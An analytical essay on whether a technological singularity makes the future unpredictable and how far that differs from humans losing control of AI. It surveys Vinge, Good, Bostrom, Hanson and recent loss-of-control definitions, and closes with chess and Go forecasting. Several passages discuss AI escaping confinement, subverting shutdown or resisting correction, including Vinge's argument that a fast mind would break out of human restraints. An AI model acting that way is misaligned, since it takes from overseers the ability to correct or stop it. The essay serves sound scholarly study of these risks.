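# Does a singularity limit what can be predicted, and is that the same as losing control?

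## Two claims made under one word

The technological singularity, or "the singularity", is the supposed point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over technical progress. In most versions that intelligence is a machine, which goes on to design better machines faster than any human laboratory could. Writers who use the word tend to claim both that nobody can foresee what happens after that point and that humans will no longer be in charge. These are separate claims, since in ordinary life people can often predict things they can't control. Astronomers, for example, can predict the minute of an eclipse a century ahead but cannot delay it.

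### From von Neumann to Vinge

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam brought the word "singularity" into this discussion in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary for his friend. He recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam paraphrased the conversation in one sentence and did not quote von Neumann. He did not mention superhuman machines there, or write that the future would be unforeseeable or out of human control.

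In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He left open whether it would be. He was willing to predict the machine's arrival, and thought it more probable than not that somebody would build it within the twentieth century.

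Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, turned "singularity" into the name of an event. In the *Singularity* entry of the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalls that the term first came up on a panel in 1982. He then wrote a January 1983 article for the magazine *Omni*, which his web page, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". Vinge wrote in the article that once people create intelligences greater than their own, "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". He was complaining partly as a novelist that realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future had become impossible. Anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. The passage is about understanding and does not discuss control.

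In *Technological Singularity*, a talk for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge (1993) described the coming change as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". In the next paragraph, he names this event the singularity and calls it a point where "our old models must be discarded". He gives no argument there connecting the loss of control to the failure of foresight.

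The essay later supports the two claims separately. To show that people could not confine a superhuman mind, Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely find a way out. Vinge argues that rules built into the machine would not help either, since rules strict enough to work would make it less able than unrestricted rivals, and human competition would favour the rivals. These arguments forecast what a fast mind would manage and what competing governments and firms would choose, so they do not depend on the future being unknowable. Vinge supports the claim of unknowability on other grounds, citing how strange a much greater mind would be and the testimony of fellow novelists who had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

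The essay also makes milder claims than its famous phrases suggest. Vinge predicts a good deal about the supposedly unknowable minds that would exist after the singularity. He expects them to communicate at widely varying bandwidths and to copy and merge pieces of themselves. He also thinks people keep some influence, because they start the process and can choose its initial conditions. He compares this to setting off an avalanche, and adds that the right nudge may not be clear.

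### Definitions that still join the claims

Later writers mostly kept the two claims together. Müller (2020), a philosopher, describes the singularity in the survey chapter *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* as the turn after which the development of AI is "out of human control and hard to predict". Müller cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil for this and reports that Kurzweil expects the event in 2045. One can consistently predict when the singularity will happen and hold that what follows is hard to predict, but only if one keeps the two forecasts separate. In December 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, explained the term to *Newsweek*'s readers as AI advancing so fast that it "transcends human control and comprehension".

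People who start from control also mix it with prediction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition on which developers have lost control once they can no longer "reliably predict or steer" a system. Uuk and colleagues say that an AI which is "merely unpredictable" can count as a loss of control under this definition, so failing to predict is enough, although the wording could be read strictly to mean that both abilities are gone. They exclude such cases from their study because, they argue, a system that actively resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that only behaves unpredictably. That reason is sound, and it shows that the definition covers two conditions of quite different severity.

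The same thing has happened in draft law. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares existing definitions of loss of control, including one from a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The bill lists behaving "in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity", alongside subverting shutdown mechanisms and exceeding the intended scope. Under that wording, a system that surprises its operators and does harm counts as out of control, even if they can switch it off the moment they notice.

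### Three schools and nine meanings

Some of the confusion arises because, by the 2000s, several groups were using the word "singularity" for different theories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, sorted these theories into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each school has a modest core claim and a strong one.

*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, while people intuitively expect the future to bring about as much change as the past did. Its strong claim is that this acceleration follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so we can predict "with fair precision" when new technologies, including AI, will arrive. This school therefore sees the singularity as about as predictable as anything in history.

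The core idea of Vinge's *event horizon* is that minds better than human ones will make a future different in kind from anything human brains have produced. In the strong version, one would have to be at least as clever as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, so the future after its arrival is "absolutely unpredictable".

Yudkowsky put Good and himself in the *intelligence explosion* school. Its core idea is Good's feedback loop, in which intelligence creates technology that can in turn improve intelligence. The strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process reaches superintelligence. A superintelligence is a system that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The strong claim is a forecast of the outcome and doesn't imply that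 the path there will be smooth.

Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, but the strong ones contradict one another. For example, someone might predict what 2099 will be like by extending today's trend in computing power past the arrival of superhuman AI. That contradicts the event horizon claim, which rules out any such forecast. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim, because progress would by then run at the speed of the machines. So one school claims that the singularity makes the future unpredictable, and another denies it. None of the six claims is about control. Someone can hold any of them and still think that people will stay in charge, or that they won't.

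Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010) lists nine meanings of "singularity" found in the literature and notes that Vinge's essay alone uses several. The list includes accelerating change and the intelligence explosion, but the meaning that bears most directly on foresight is the "prediction horizon", where rapid change or the emergence of superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict "from our current limited knowledge and experience". This wording ties the limit to what an observer knows, so the limit can shift as the observer learns. Forecasters need a stricter definition, in which a prediction horizon is how far ahead a given observer can forecast a given quantity to a given accuracy. That horizon can be a week for rainfall and a thousand years for eclipses, and it lengthens when somebody builds a better model.

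Two other entries touch on control without naming it. One is a "phase transition" to new forms of organisation, for instance when artificial intelligences succeed humanity, or when individuals merge into a larger whole with its own layer of control above them, much as single cells once merged into bodies. The other is a "complexity disaster", in which a more interconnected world brings greater benefits but grows less stable until a crisis changes its dynamics. People might lose control of events in either case, but Sandberg does not list loss of control as a meaning of "singularity". Sandberg also quotes Good's passage on the last invention but stops just before the condition about keeping the machine under control, a small sign of how easily the issue is left out.

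### What it would mean for the future to be unpredictable

The *threshold* is the point in time, or in capability, beyond which one of these claims is meant to hold. The unpredictability claim is that nobody can usefully forecast, from before the threshold, what happens beyond it. To predict, in this sense, is to give some possible futures higher probability than others, for stated reasons. A weather service that puts the chance of rain at 70 per cent has made a prediction, even though it is not certain.

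How far a singularity limits prediction depends largely on what is being forecast. A forecast may concern timing, as when Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It may concern the path to that intelligence, for which Vinge listed four possibilities: a computer program, a network that "wakes up", a close coupling of people and machines, or biology. It may also concern a particular system's individual actions, or the final outcome, such as whether humans survive. Success in predicting one of these tells us little about the others. An insurer, for example, can estimate closely how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones.

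The claim also comes in different strengths, and the same author can slide between them.

- *Forecasts get worse.* Errors grow and probabilities spread out, though a careful forecaster still beats a guess. Müller's "hard to predict" asks for no more than this.
- *Details cannot be forecast.* Broad features of the future stay within reach, but the particulars do not. This is roughly the position of the novelist in Vinge's 1983 article, who needs particulars to write a scene.
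- *Nothing can be known.* In a remark that the writer Kevin Kelly quoted, and that Elon University reproduces in its profile of Vinge, things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

If nothing can be known about the time after the singularity, as the strongest version of the first claim holds, then nobody can know that humans will not be in control. The machines might turn out to be perfectly obedient. Anyone who wants to assert both claims has to accept a weaker form of the first. Vinge does so in practice in his own essay, where he says the posthuman era could be "pretty bad" and discusses human extinction as one possibility.

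### What it would mean to lose control

Control is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including by correcting errors as they appear. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also bases its definition on setting and achieving goals. The loss-of-control claim is that humans can no longer direct or correct what AI systems do beyond the threshold.

The closest thing to an agreed definition of loss of control comes from *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It defines the term as scenarios in which humans no longer control advanced AI systems and have "no clear path" to getting that control back. The definition covers both AI systems that actively undermine the measures meant to restrain them and people who passively hand over one decision after another. The glossary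 defines control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, often in a feedback loop, so that it behaves as desired. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats this definition. Neither the definition of control nor that of loss of control depends on whether people can predict what will happen.

The phrase "no clear path" sets the Singapore wording apart from some other definitions. Stix and colleagues point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat loss of control as irreversible. Other fields use the term for events that people routinely recover from. Road-safety engineers apply it to a skidding car, and aviation authorities apply it to an aircraft that departs from its intended flight path. Even the more severe definitions leave some room for recovery. In the International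 AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized by ASIS, an association of security professionals, regaining control may be expensive "or even impossible".

Stix and colleagues grade events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. A *deviation* does some damage and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is hard to stop. *Strict* loss of control is permanent, and human extinction is the standard example. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such events, also treats loss of control as "a matter of degree" and contrasts this with older writing on AI safety, in which a capable system was either under human control or not. By the broadest standard in that study, a chatbot getting around one of its guardrails counts as a loss-of-control event.

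A singularity calls for a much stronger sense of losing control. Correcting errors is part of control, so if somebody notices and repairs a lapse, control is still working, even if it isn't working well. Vinge's phrase "beyond any hope of control" describes an irreversible loss. It also matters who loses control. Uuk and colleagues take the developer's point of view, but a stolen system that obeys the thief is outside its developer's control and still under human control. The loss-of-control claim that belongs with the singularity is that no human can direct or correct the systems and that none will regain the ability.

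A thing can be predictable or not, and under control or not, and everyday life has examples of all four combinations. Which combination applies depends on what one asks about the thing. For example, the owner of the dog in the table cannot predict the next tug on the lead, but can say with some confidence that they will both be home by six.

| | People control it | People do not control it |
|---|---|---|
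| **Predictable** | A lift: press the button for the fourth floor and it stops at the fourth floor | The tide: the harbour's tables give its time months ahead, and nobody can hold it back |
| **Not predictable** | A dog on a lead: its owner cannot say where it will pull next, and can stop it when it does | A lightning strike: nobody knows which tree it will hit, and nobody can call it off |

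## The argument that greater minds cannot be foreseen

Vinge never set out his case for unknowability as a list of premises, but a reader can assemble one from his 1993 essay and from the short version that Yudkowsky (2007) attributes to him:

1. Beyond the threshold, minds greater than human minds will drive progress.
2. To foresee what such a mind will do, one must be able to think what it thinks.
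3. Humans cannot think what it thinks.
4. Humans therefore cannot foresee what happens beyond the threshold.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that only an equal or greater mind can foresee what a mind will do. In Yudkowsky's wording, the forecaster would have to be "at least that smart". Vinge's essay does not state this premise as crisply, but it draws a distinction that the argument needs. Vinge calls a machine weakly superhuman if it thinks as people do but much faster, and strongly superhuman if its thinking is better in some deeper way. To illustrate the difference, he imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. Given enough time, people could in principle think anything that a weakly superhuman machine thinks, so for such a machine the argument shows only that human forecasts would come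 too late. The premise that humans cannot think what the machine thinks holds only if the machine is strongly superhuman, and Vinge admits that it is hard to say precisely what such a machine would be like.

Even if all three premises are true, they do not show that nothing can be known about the time after the threshold. Events depend on more than what the most intelligent minds think. A person can also be unsure of a stronger player's next move but quite sure who will win. The first premise is itself a forecast about the time after the threshold, so anyone who accepts it already accepts that something can be known about that time.

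The definition in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* includes inherent unpredictability. The futurist group still predicts profound changes, because it expects superintelligent beings to have ideas that nobody can now conceive. It compares the situation to a nuclear bomb wired to a radioactive trigger, which is cause for alarm even though nobody can predict the moment of decay.

### Animals and novelists

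Vinge supports the argument with some testimony and with a comparison to animals, which he uses for several purposes. One is to argue that change will be rapid. Natural selection solves a problem by letting creatures live or die, while people can run through the possibilities in their heads, thousands of times faster. Machines will do this faster still, so Vinge expects a future as different from the human past "as we humans are from the lower animals". Elsewhere he uses the comparison to make a point about control, remarking that Good's ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

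The example of the sped-up dog comes closest to the question of whether one kind of mind can follow another. It suggests that speed alone does not turn a lesser mind into a greater one. But a dog can still predict some things about its owner. Most dogs know, for example, that picking up the lead means a walk. Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction?* (2025) similarly argues that a dog may not comprehend why people read books, but it understands a good deal about people in its own way, perhaps including things they have not noticed themselves.

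Vinge takes his evidence from science-fiction writers, who felt an "opaque wall" ahead of them. They could once set their fantasies millions of years in the future, he writes, and galactic empires might have seemed to belong to posthumans. By 1993, even an empire of a few planets seemed to lie beyond the wall. In a later reprint of the essay, Vinge added that one could sort space adventures by how their writers dealt with superhuman machines. Writers had "a bag of tricks", he said, for denying that such machines were possible or keeping them at a safe distance from the plot.

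Novelists find it hard to invent the words of a character cleverer than themselves, but forecasters usually need much less detail. A demographer can estimate how many people will live in Lagos in 2050 without being able to predict what any of them will say.

According to Classics of Science Fiction, science fiction writers have long attempted what the magazine editor John W. Campbell supposedly told Vinge he could not do. In the 1950s, Campbell's own magazine was full of stories about telepathy and other psychic powers. Those stories don't settle much either, since a reader can picture someone with godlike powers without understanding how that person thinks.

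### What the critics of 1998 said

Conversations about the singularity tended to range so widely that nobody examined any one point for long. To get a more critical discussion, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Thirteen commented, Vinge answered them all, and people on a mailing list then argued about the subject for two weeks. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted comments by eight of the contributors.

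Vinge noticed that the commentators in Hanson's exchange mostly doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three ideas that people were calling the singularity. He named them Verticality (extremely rapid technological progress), Superintelligence (the creation of minds greater than human ones) and Unpredictability. He thought the first two could happen while parts of the future stayed predictable, and he regretted that some people had made Unpredictability part of the definition. He called it a very strong claim because it means that nobody before the singularity could ever learn what will follow it, by any method, and not just that nobody knows now. If that were true, nobody would have a reason to try to steer events.

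Bostrom then made some forecasts of his own. He expected a superintelligence to colonise space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent superintelligences competed, which he suspected might not happen, he expected economic rationality to explain some of their behaviour. He also suggested that the values of whoever built the first superintelligence might determine how the world ended up, an idea he called the track hypothesis.

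Any of these forecasts could be wrong. A superintelligence might have no interest in distant stars, for instance. But defending Unpredictability would require showing that the forecasts are no better supported than their opposites, and they do seem better supported. Matter and energy are useful for many purposes, so an agent with unknown aims probably has a use for more of them. Competitors that waste their resources tend to lose to those that don't. This reasoning starts from the agent's situation and doesn't require thinking its thoughts, so it counts against the premise that only an equal can foresee what a mind will do.

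Bostrom allowed that posthumans might be incomprehensible in the sense that people today could not imagine what it would feel like to live among them, just as a goldfish cannot imagine a human life. He did not think this would stop people from usefully predicting much of what posthumans did.

Vinge had said that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to goldfish. Hanson objected to this comparison, which ranks minds on a single scale and assumes that no creature can understand one much higher up. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem to have no abstract thought. Humans have it, along with language and several sciences of mind, so they can reason about unfamiliar minds. He pointed out that even quite stupid computer programs can take in almost any idea explained in enough detail, and that people had learned a great deal about quantum computers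 after only a few years of serious study. Groups also understand things that none of their members understands, so humanity can understand more than any one brain can. Hanson accepted that new kinds of mind might make the future harder to foresee, but he saw no sharp point beyond which it becomes unforeseeable.

Damien Sullivan, another commentator, went further, comparing a superhuman mind and a human one to two computers with different amounts of memory. He thought a broad-minded person with enough time and information could understand anything that a superhuman mind did.

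Hanson and Sullivan give good reasons to think that a superhuman mind could explain itself to people, which counts against the idea that humans would be permanently baffled. Their case that people could predict what it would come up with is weaker, because following a proof is much easier than finding one, and a forecaster lacks the explanation and often the time. Their replies therefore leave open that a superhuman mind would make discoveries no human forecaster had guessed.

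On the mailing list, the programmer Hal Finney (1998) accepted the comparison with lower animals. He thought insects probably understand nothing in the human sense, but asked whether their instincts predict human behaviour well enough for their own purposes. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and enough people try to catch them for the instinct to be useful. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have long lived well off humans without any idea what humans are thinking. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour while missing nearly all of the thought behind it.

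If humans are to greater minds as insects are to humans, they can expect to predict some broad regularities in how those minds behave, but not what they invent. An instinct that has served cockroaches for thousands of years does not protect them from a newly invented insecticide.

### Limits that apply to any mind

The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean unpredictable. He required only that a prediction give some outcomes a higher probability than others, so a forecaster makes progress just by ruling out some futures.

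Nielsen thought that science already rules out many feats for any machine, however clever. If relativity is right, a faster-than-light signal would allow messages to the past, so such signals are very probably impossible. Computer scientists have also proved that no efficient method for ordinary computers can solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. A machine could in principle solve any case of it given enough time, but even modest cases would need more time and memory than any machine could have.

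His best example is from 1982, when two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. So people can discover a limit on future technology without knowing what that technology will be, and existing theories may imply limits that no one has found yet.

This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks that a superintelligence could do anything. Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity any goal might be attainable if a human could state it and measure success objectively, but he accepted the reply and agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that were not attainable. Such limits narrow the future only slightly, though. A passenger who knows a train's top speed can work out which towns it cannot reach by noon, but not which line it will take. Nielsen was unsure that anyone could say much about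 politics, economies or social institutions after the singularity, since forecasters do badly on these subjects even within existing societies.

Sandberg was more worried about what the claim does to people who believe it. In a passage that the writer Damien Broderick quoted in the exchange, he complained that many discussions end with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, and he compared this to religious believers ending a discussion by appealing to the will of God. Sandberg was criticising what he called the Transcension, in which people turn into something completely different and unknowable, which he listed separately from the prediction horizon. Hanson turned the complaint against Vinge's word "unknowable", which he called "a mental block" for many people who might otherwise think seriously about the future.

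In the same exchange, for example, Yudkowsky answered the question of what life would be like after the singularity with "Mu", a Zen term for rejecting a question. Yet he had just forecast that human bodies and human society would not survive it.

Sandberg's warning is a reason to test the claim before accepting it, because people who accept it are likely to stop looking for forecasts that would refute it. The warning is not evidence about what can be predicted, since a belief can discourage inquiry and still be true.

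### Vinge's answer

Hanson argued that any creature with a human level of thought could understand higher levels, at least in general terms. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this, a bigger concession than his famous phrases suggest. His intuition still favoured strong unknowability, but he said several of his reasons depended on assumptions about what superhuman minds would be like.

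Vinge had also come to find a more modest picture of superhuman minds increasingly plausible. Most of what goes on in a human mind is unconscious, and the same might be true of a superhuman one. Its conscious part might be not much deeper than a person, but draw on a vast organisation beneath it. Such a creature would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition, which Vinge called "fairly imaginable".

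The milder claim, which he called "still very credible", was that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds and saw no conflict between doing so and this claim. He thought such speculation would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition turned out to be gradual. He also gave Finney and the rest of the mailing list a ranked set of bets, though he called it foolish to do so. He put a very sudden takeoff first, followed by no singularity at all, on the grounds that people would never learn to manage complex software. These bets concern whether and how the singularity might arrive, and cover little of what would follow it.

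"Less understandable" does not mean "less predictable". Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they could predict its effects on a headache well. Machines that nobody understands might be predictable in the same way, if they behaved consistently and people had time to observe them. Vinge (2005) made the claim about prediction explicitly, writing in slides for a talk that what lies beyond the singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". This is also a comparison, so it allows that a good deal could still be known.

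By September 1998, when Hanson sent his post *Singularity* to the mailing list, the exchange had narrowed the disagreement. He was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and found it hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable". Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would agree that it is very difficult to envision what our descendants might become after another billion years of improving their technology. Vinge's view was radical because he expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson doubted that pace, but whether or not he was right, his comparison is useful because it treats the singularity as a point where the near future becomes as hard to foresee as the distant future ordinarily is.

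### Whose horizon it is

Vinge's word "intrinsically" suggests that the limit on prediction is a property of the future itself. Bostrom (1997) had already given a reason to doubt this in a mailing-list email headed *Re: Black Goo*. He was replying to another member, Dan Clemmensen, who had defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom argued that such a singularity depends on who is looking and when. If he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, then by Clemmensen's definition the singularity would not occur for him, even if computing power exploded and change sped up immensely, just as everybody had imagined. Bostrom preferred to keep the word "singularity" for the explosion and to call the limit on prediction "the horizon".

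Alexander Chislenko drew a similar conclusion in the 1998 exchange. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer. He thought most people had already reached their own horizon, since they did not understand how the technology and institutions around them worked and would find the future about equally confusing whatever happened.

Like a sailor's horizon, a prediction horizon is a real limit whose position depends on the observer. It also depends on the question and on what the observer knows, so it moved a little in 1982, when physicists found a limit on copying quantum states. The arrival of superintelligence could in principle have a date that everyone agreed on, but a prediction horizon can't. The claim that "the future is unpredictable after the singularity" therefore leaves out who is predicting, what they are predicting and what they know.

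One could reply that living before the singularity limits what anyone can predict about it. The philosopher David Roden (2011) defends a version of this view. He grants that humans might in principle be able to understand posthumans. But he argues that people could describe how posthumans differ from them only during or after what he calls a disconnection, when posthumans split off from humanity. Until then, he says, people cannot know how the split might happen or judge whether it would be good.

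Roden's barrier applies only until posthumans exist, so it is much milder than Vinge's wall. It is also less complete than he suggests, because Bostrom's and Nielsen's arguments apply to any powerful agent and can be made before one exists. Roden infers that people who want to understand posthuman life have an interest in creating it or becoming part of it. But if nobody can judge that life in advance, choosing it is as uninformed as refusing it.

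### Popper's argument applies at every date

The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar conclusion decades earlier without mentioning superhuman minds. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he set out to refute the view, which he attributed to Marxists, that a science of history could predict the course of human events. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no rational or scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow. He concluded that no such method can predict the future course of history.

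Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Karl Popper's reason for the crucial step, that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If somebody in 1957 had known clearly what the internet would be and how it would work, much of the discovery would already have been made.

Popper argues about future scientists much as Vinge argues about a superhuman mind, that a forecaster could foresee their thoughts only by already having them. But Popper's argument applies in any year. In 1857 it applied to the science of 1957, when every scientist involved was human. If the argument is enough to make the future unpredictable, then the future has always been unpredictable, and this does not begin with the singularity.

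Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* raises the objection that the argument is true by definition. Popper counts as "future knowledge" only what nobody knows yet, so nobody can know any of it now. The article compares him to a professor who warns a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, we have to look at the historical record to know that important discoveries lie ahead, and the article agrees that the record suggests they do.

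The more damaging objection here is that people can know something about a discovery without having made it. Mises Wire gives the example of people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television and could describe what it would do, but did not know how to build a set. So Popper's argument shows at most that people cannot foresee the content of a discovery, which leaves open foreseeing that somebody will make one, or roughly how people will use it.

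A singularity could still make Popper's limit matter more, though the forecaster's problem would be the same in kind. The limit depends on how many consequential discoveries are made between the forecast and the date it concerns. If machines made discoveries ten times as fast as people do now, a ten-year forecast would span as many unknown discoveries as a hundred-year forecast does today.

### The version that survives

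The claim that nothing can be known beyond the threshold is wrong, because one well-founded forecast would refute it and the limits Nielsen described support several. Vinge's first premise also contradicts it. He continued to support strong unknowability on intuition, but admitted that he had no decisive answer to Hanson.

The claim that details cannot be forecast holds, at least for details that depend on discoveries nobody has made. A person in 1998 could reasonably have expected a superintelligence to seek energy and obey the laws of physics, but could not have said what it would invent. However, nobody can say what human inventors will invent either, so this limit is not unique to a singularity. A unique limit would exist only if humans could never understand some superhuman thoughts, even with an explanation. The main support for that idea is the comparison with animals, which is weak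 because people, unlike goldfish, can understand explanations.

That leaves the mildest version of the argument, that forecasts would get worse. A singularity probably would shorten the range of many forecasts, mainly because more discoveries would happen each year. How much it would shorten them depends on the speed of progress, which cannot be inferred from the nature of minds.

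## Predicting the result without predicting the moves

Vinge's case for unknowability depends on the premise that only an equal or greater mind can foresee what a mind will do. Chess and Go offer a test of this premise, because computer programs now play both far better than any person. Although people are poor at predicting all of such a program's moves, they are often very good at predicting who will win.

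### Vinge's Principle

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A spectator who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could have played the same moves at another board and done as well as the machine. So anyone who plays chess worse than Deep Blue cannot predict all of its moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, gives the general rule that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Deep Blue's programmers, too, had to give up being able to predict its moves unaided in order to build a program that played better than they did.

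The rule does not apply to games simple enough for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, a child who has learned the right replies can draw against any mind. It also applies only when the forecaster has no machine to help, since somebody with a copy of a program can often run it and see what it does. A reader of the Arbital entry correctly objected that a person could even do Deep Blue's calculations on paper, though the reader admitted that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. For a program like Deep Blue, then, the rule limits what people can work out during the game, which is a weaker limit than the one Vinge had in mind for minds that think in some deeper way.

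Arbital adds that as a chess program gets stronger, people become surer that it will eventually win but less sure of its next move. *Vingean uncertainty* means being unsure what a more capable agent will do next but confident of the result it will reach. Deep Blue's programmers could be confident of the result because they knew what it was trying to do and had good evidence that it could do it, but they couldn't use this knowledge to predict its individual moves.

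### The same game in bits

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan (2024), in *Time and Difficulty*, puts a bright beginner at 1000, a good club player at 1600, a master at 2200 and a contender for the world championship at 2800. He lists the chess program Stockfish 16 at 3544. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, the player's expected score is

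1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players each expect 0.5. With a gap of 800 points, as between a master and a player rated 1400, the stronger player expects 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Stockfish's lead of 744 points over a championship contender gives almost the same figure.

To compare uncertainty about the result with uncertainty about the moves, we can measure both in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. If we ignore draws and treat the game as a bet that the stronger player wins 99 times in 100, the uncertainty about the result is

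−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits.

If a spectator finds four moves equally plausible each time the stronger player is to move, their uncertainty about each move is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. That is about 25 times their uncertainty about the game's result. The chance of guessing 40 such moves correctly would be about one in 10²⁴.

The spectator can be confident of the result because they know the master chooses moves that lead to a win. If an opponent instead chose among the same four moves by rolling a four-sided die, the spectator would be exactly as unsure of each move but would have no reason to expect that player to win. The spectator should also interpret surprising moves differently. If the master plays a move that looked poor, the most likely explanation is that it is better than it looked, whereas the same move chosen by a die roll is probably just a poor move.

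### Experts who did not see it coming

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts from two people who worked on AlphaGo. Go players learn from childhood to play a move called the shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played one on the fifth line as move 37 of the second game. David Silver, who was with the DeepMind team in Seoul, recalls that some Go players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot watched with colleagues in DeepMind's London office, where Lucas Baker, who knew both Go and the technology, was explaining the moves. Baker was taken aback and many people in the room could not explain the move, but AlphaGo won the game.

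AlphaGo's developers could not foresee the move, as Vinge's Principle implies, and they were not confident of the result either. Lanctot remembers that they spent the next hour or two unsure how the game would unfold. Knowing that a program is trying to win supports a confident forecast only if one also knows that it is the stronger player, which the match was being held to find out.

Poker players had more reason to be confident, because a program had lost to professionals in 2015. Many concluded that machines were a long way from threatening them. But in 2017, a program called Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em by a margin that some people had thought impossible. The players had based their forecast on a record that was two years out of date. Noam Brown, who led the team behind Libratus, recalls that at the end of each day the team gave the professionals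 a log of every hand the program had held. A player normally sees perhaps a third of the hands that an opponent takes to the end. Even so, studying the program's past play did not make up for its greater skill.

### How predictable the moves are

A forecaster can still say a good deal about moves by using probabilities. Regan built a model that gives a probability to every legal move in a position. It takes the value of each move from strong chess programs and uses the player's rating to set three numbers, which represent strategic judgement, consistency in tactical positions, and how far the player is swayed by moves that look good only at first glance. Regan fitted the model to in-person games from 2010 to 2019, grouped by rating from 1025 to 2825.

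In the model, the probability of an inferior move is the best move's probability raised to a power, and the power is larger for worse moves. For instance, if the best move has a probability of 1/2, a slightly worse one might have (1/2)², or 1/4, and two still worse moves might have (1/2)³, or 1/8 each. A forecaster who knows these four probabilities has 1.75 bits of uncertainty about the move, slightly less than the 2 bits there would be if all four were equally likely.

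Current models do about that well on real games. In *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, Marcus (2026) tested three of them on 28,000 positions from fast online games. The best model's first choice matched the human's move 57.5 per cent of the time. On average (a geometric mean), it gave the human's move a probability of 27.9 per cent, or about 1.8 bits. It did better with stronger players, predicting 62.7 per cent of moves by those rated above 2600 but only 48.5 per cent by those rated between 600 and 1000.

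The better players were easier to predict, which is consistent with Vinge's Principle because these forecasters are machines trained on enormous numbers of games, and Regan's model relies on programs that play better than the people whose moves it predicts. A person trying to predict Stockfish's moves has no such advantage.

The principle rules out predicting every move a stronger player makes, but a much weaker player can still predict most of them. Marcus gives the example of a model that puts 95 per cent of its probability on the right move and 5 per cent on strange blunders. If it chose its own moves with those probabilities, it would blunder about twice in a 40-move game and lose to a competent opponent.

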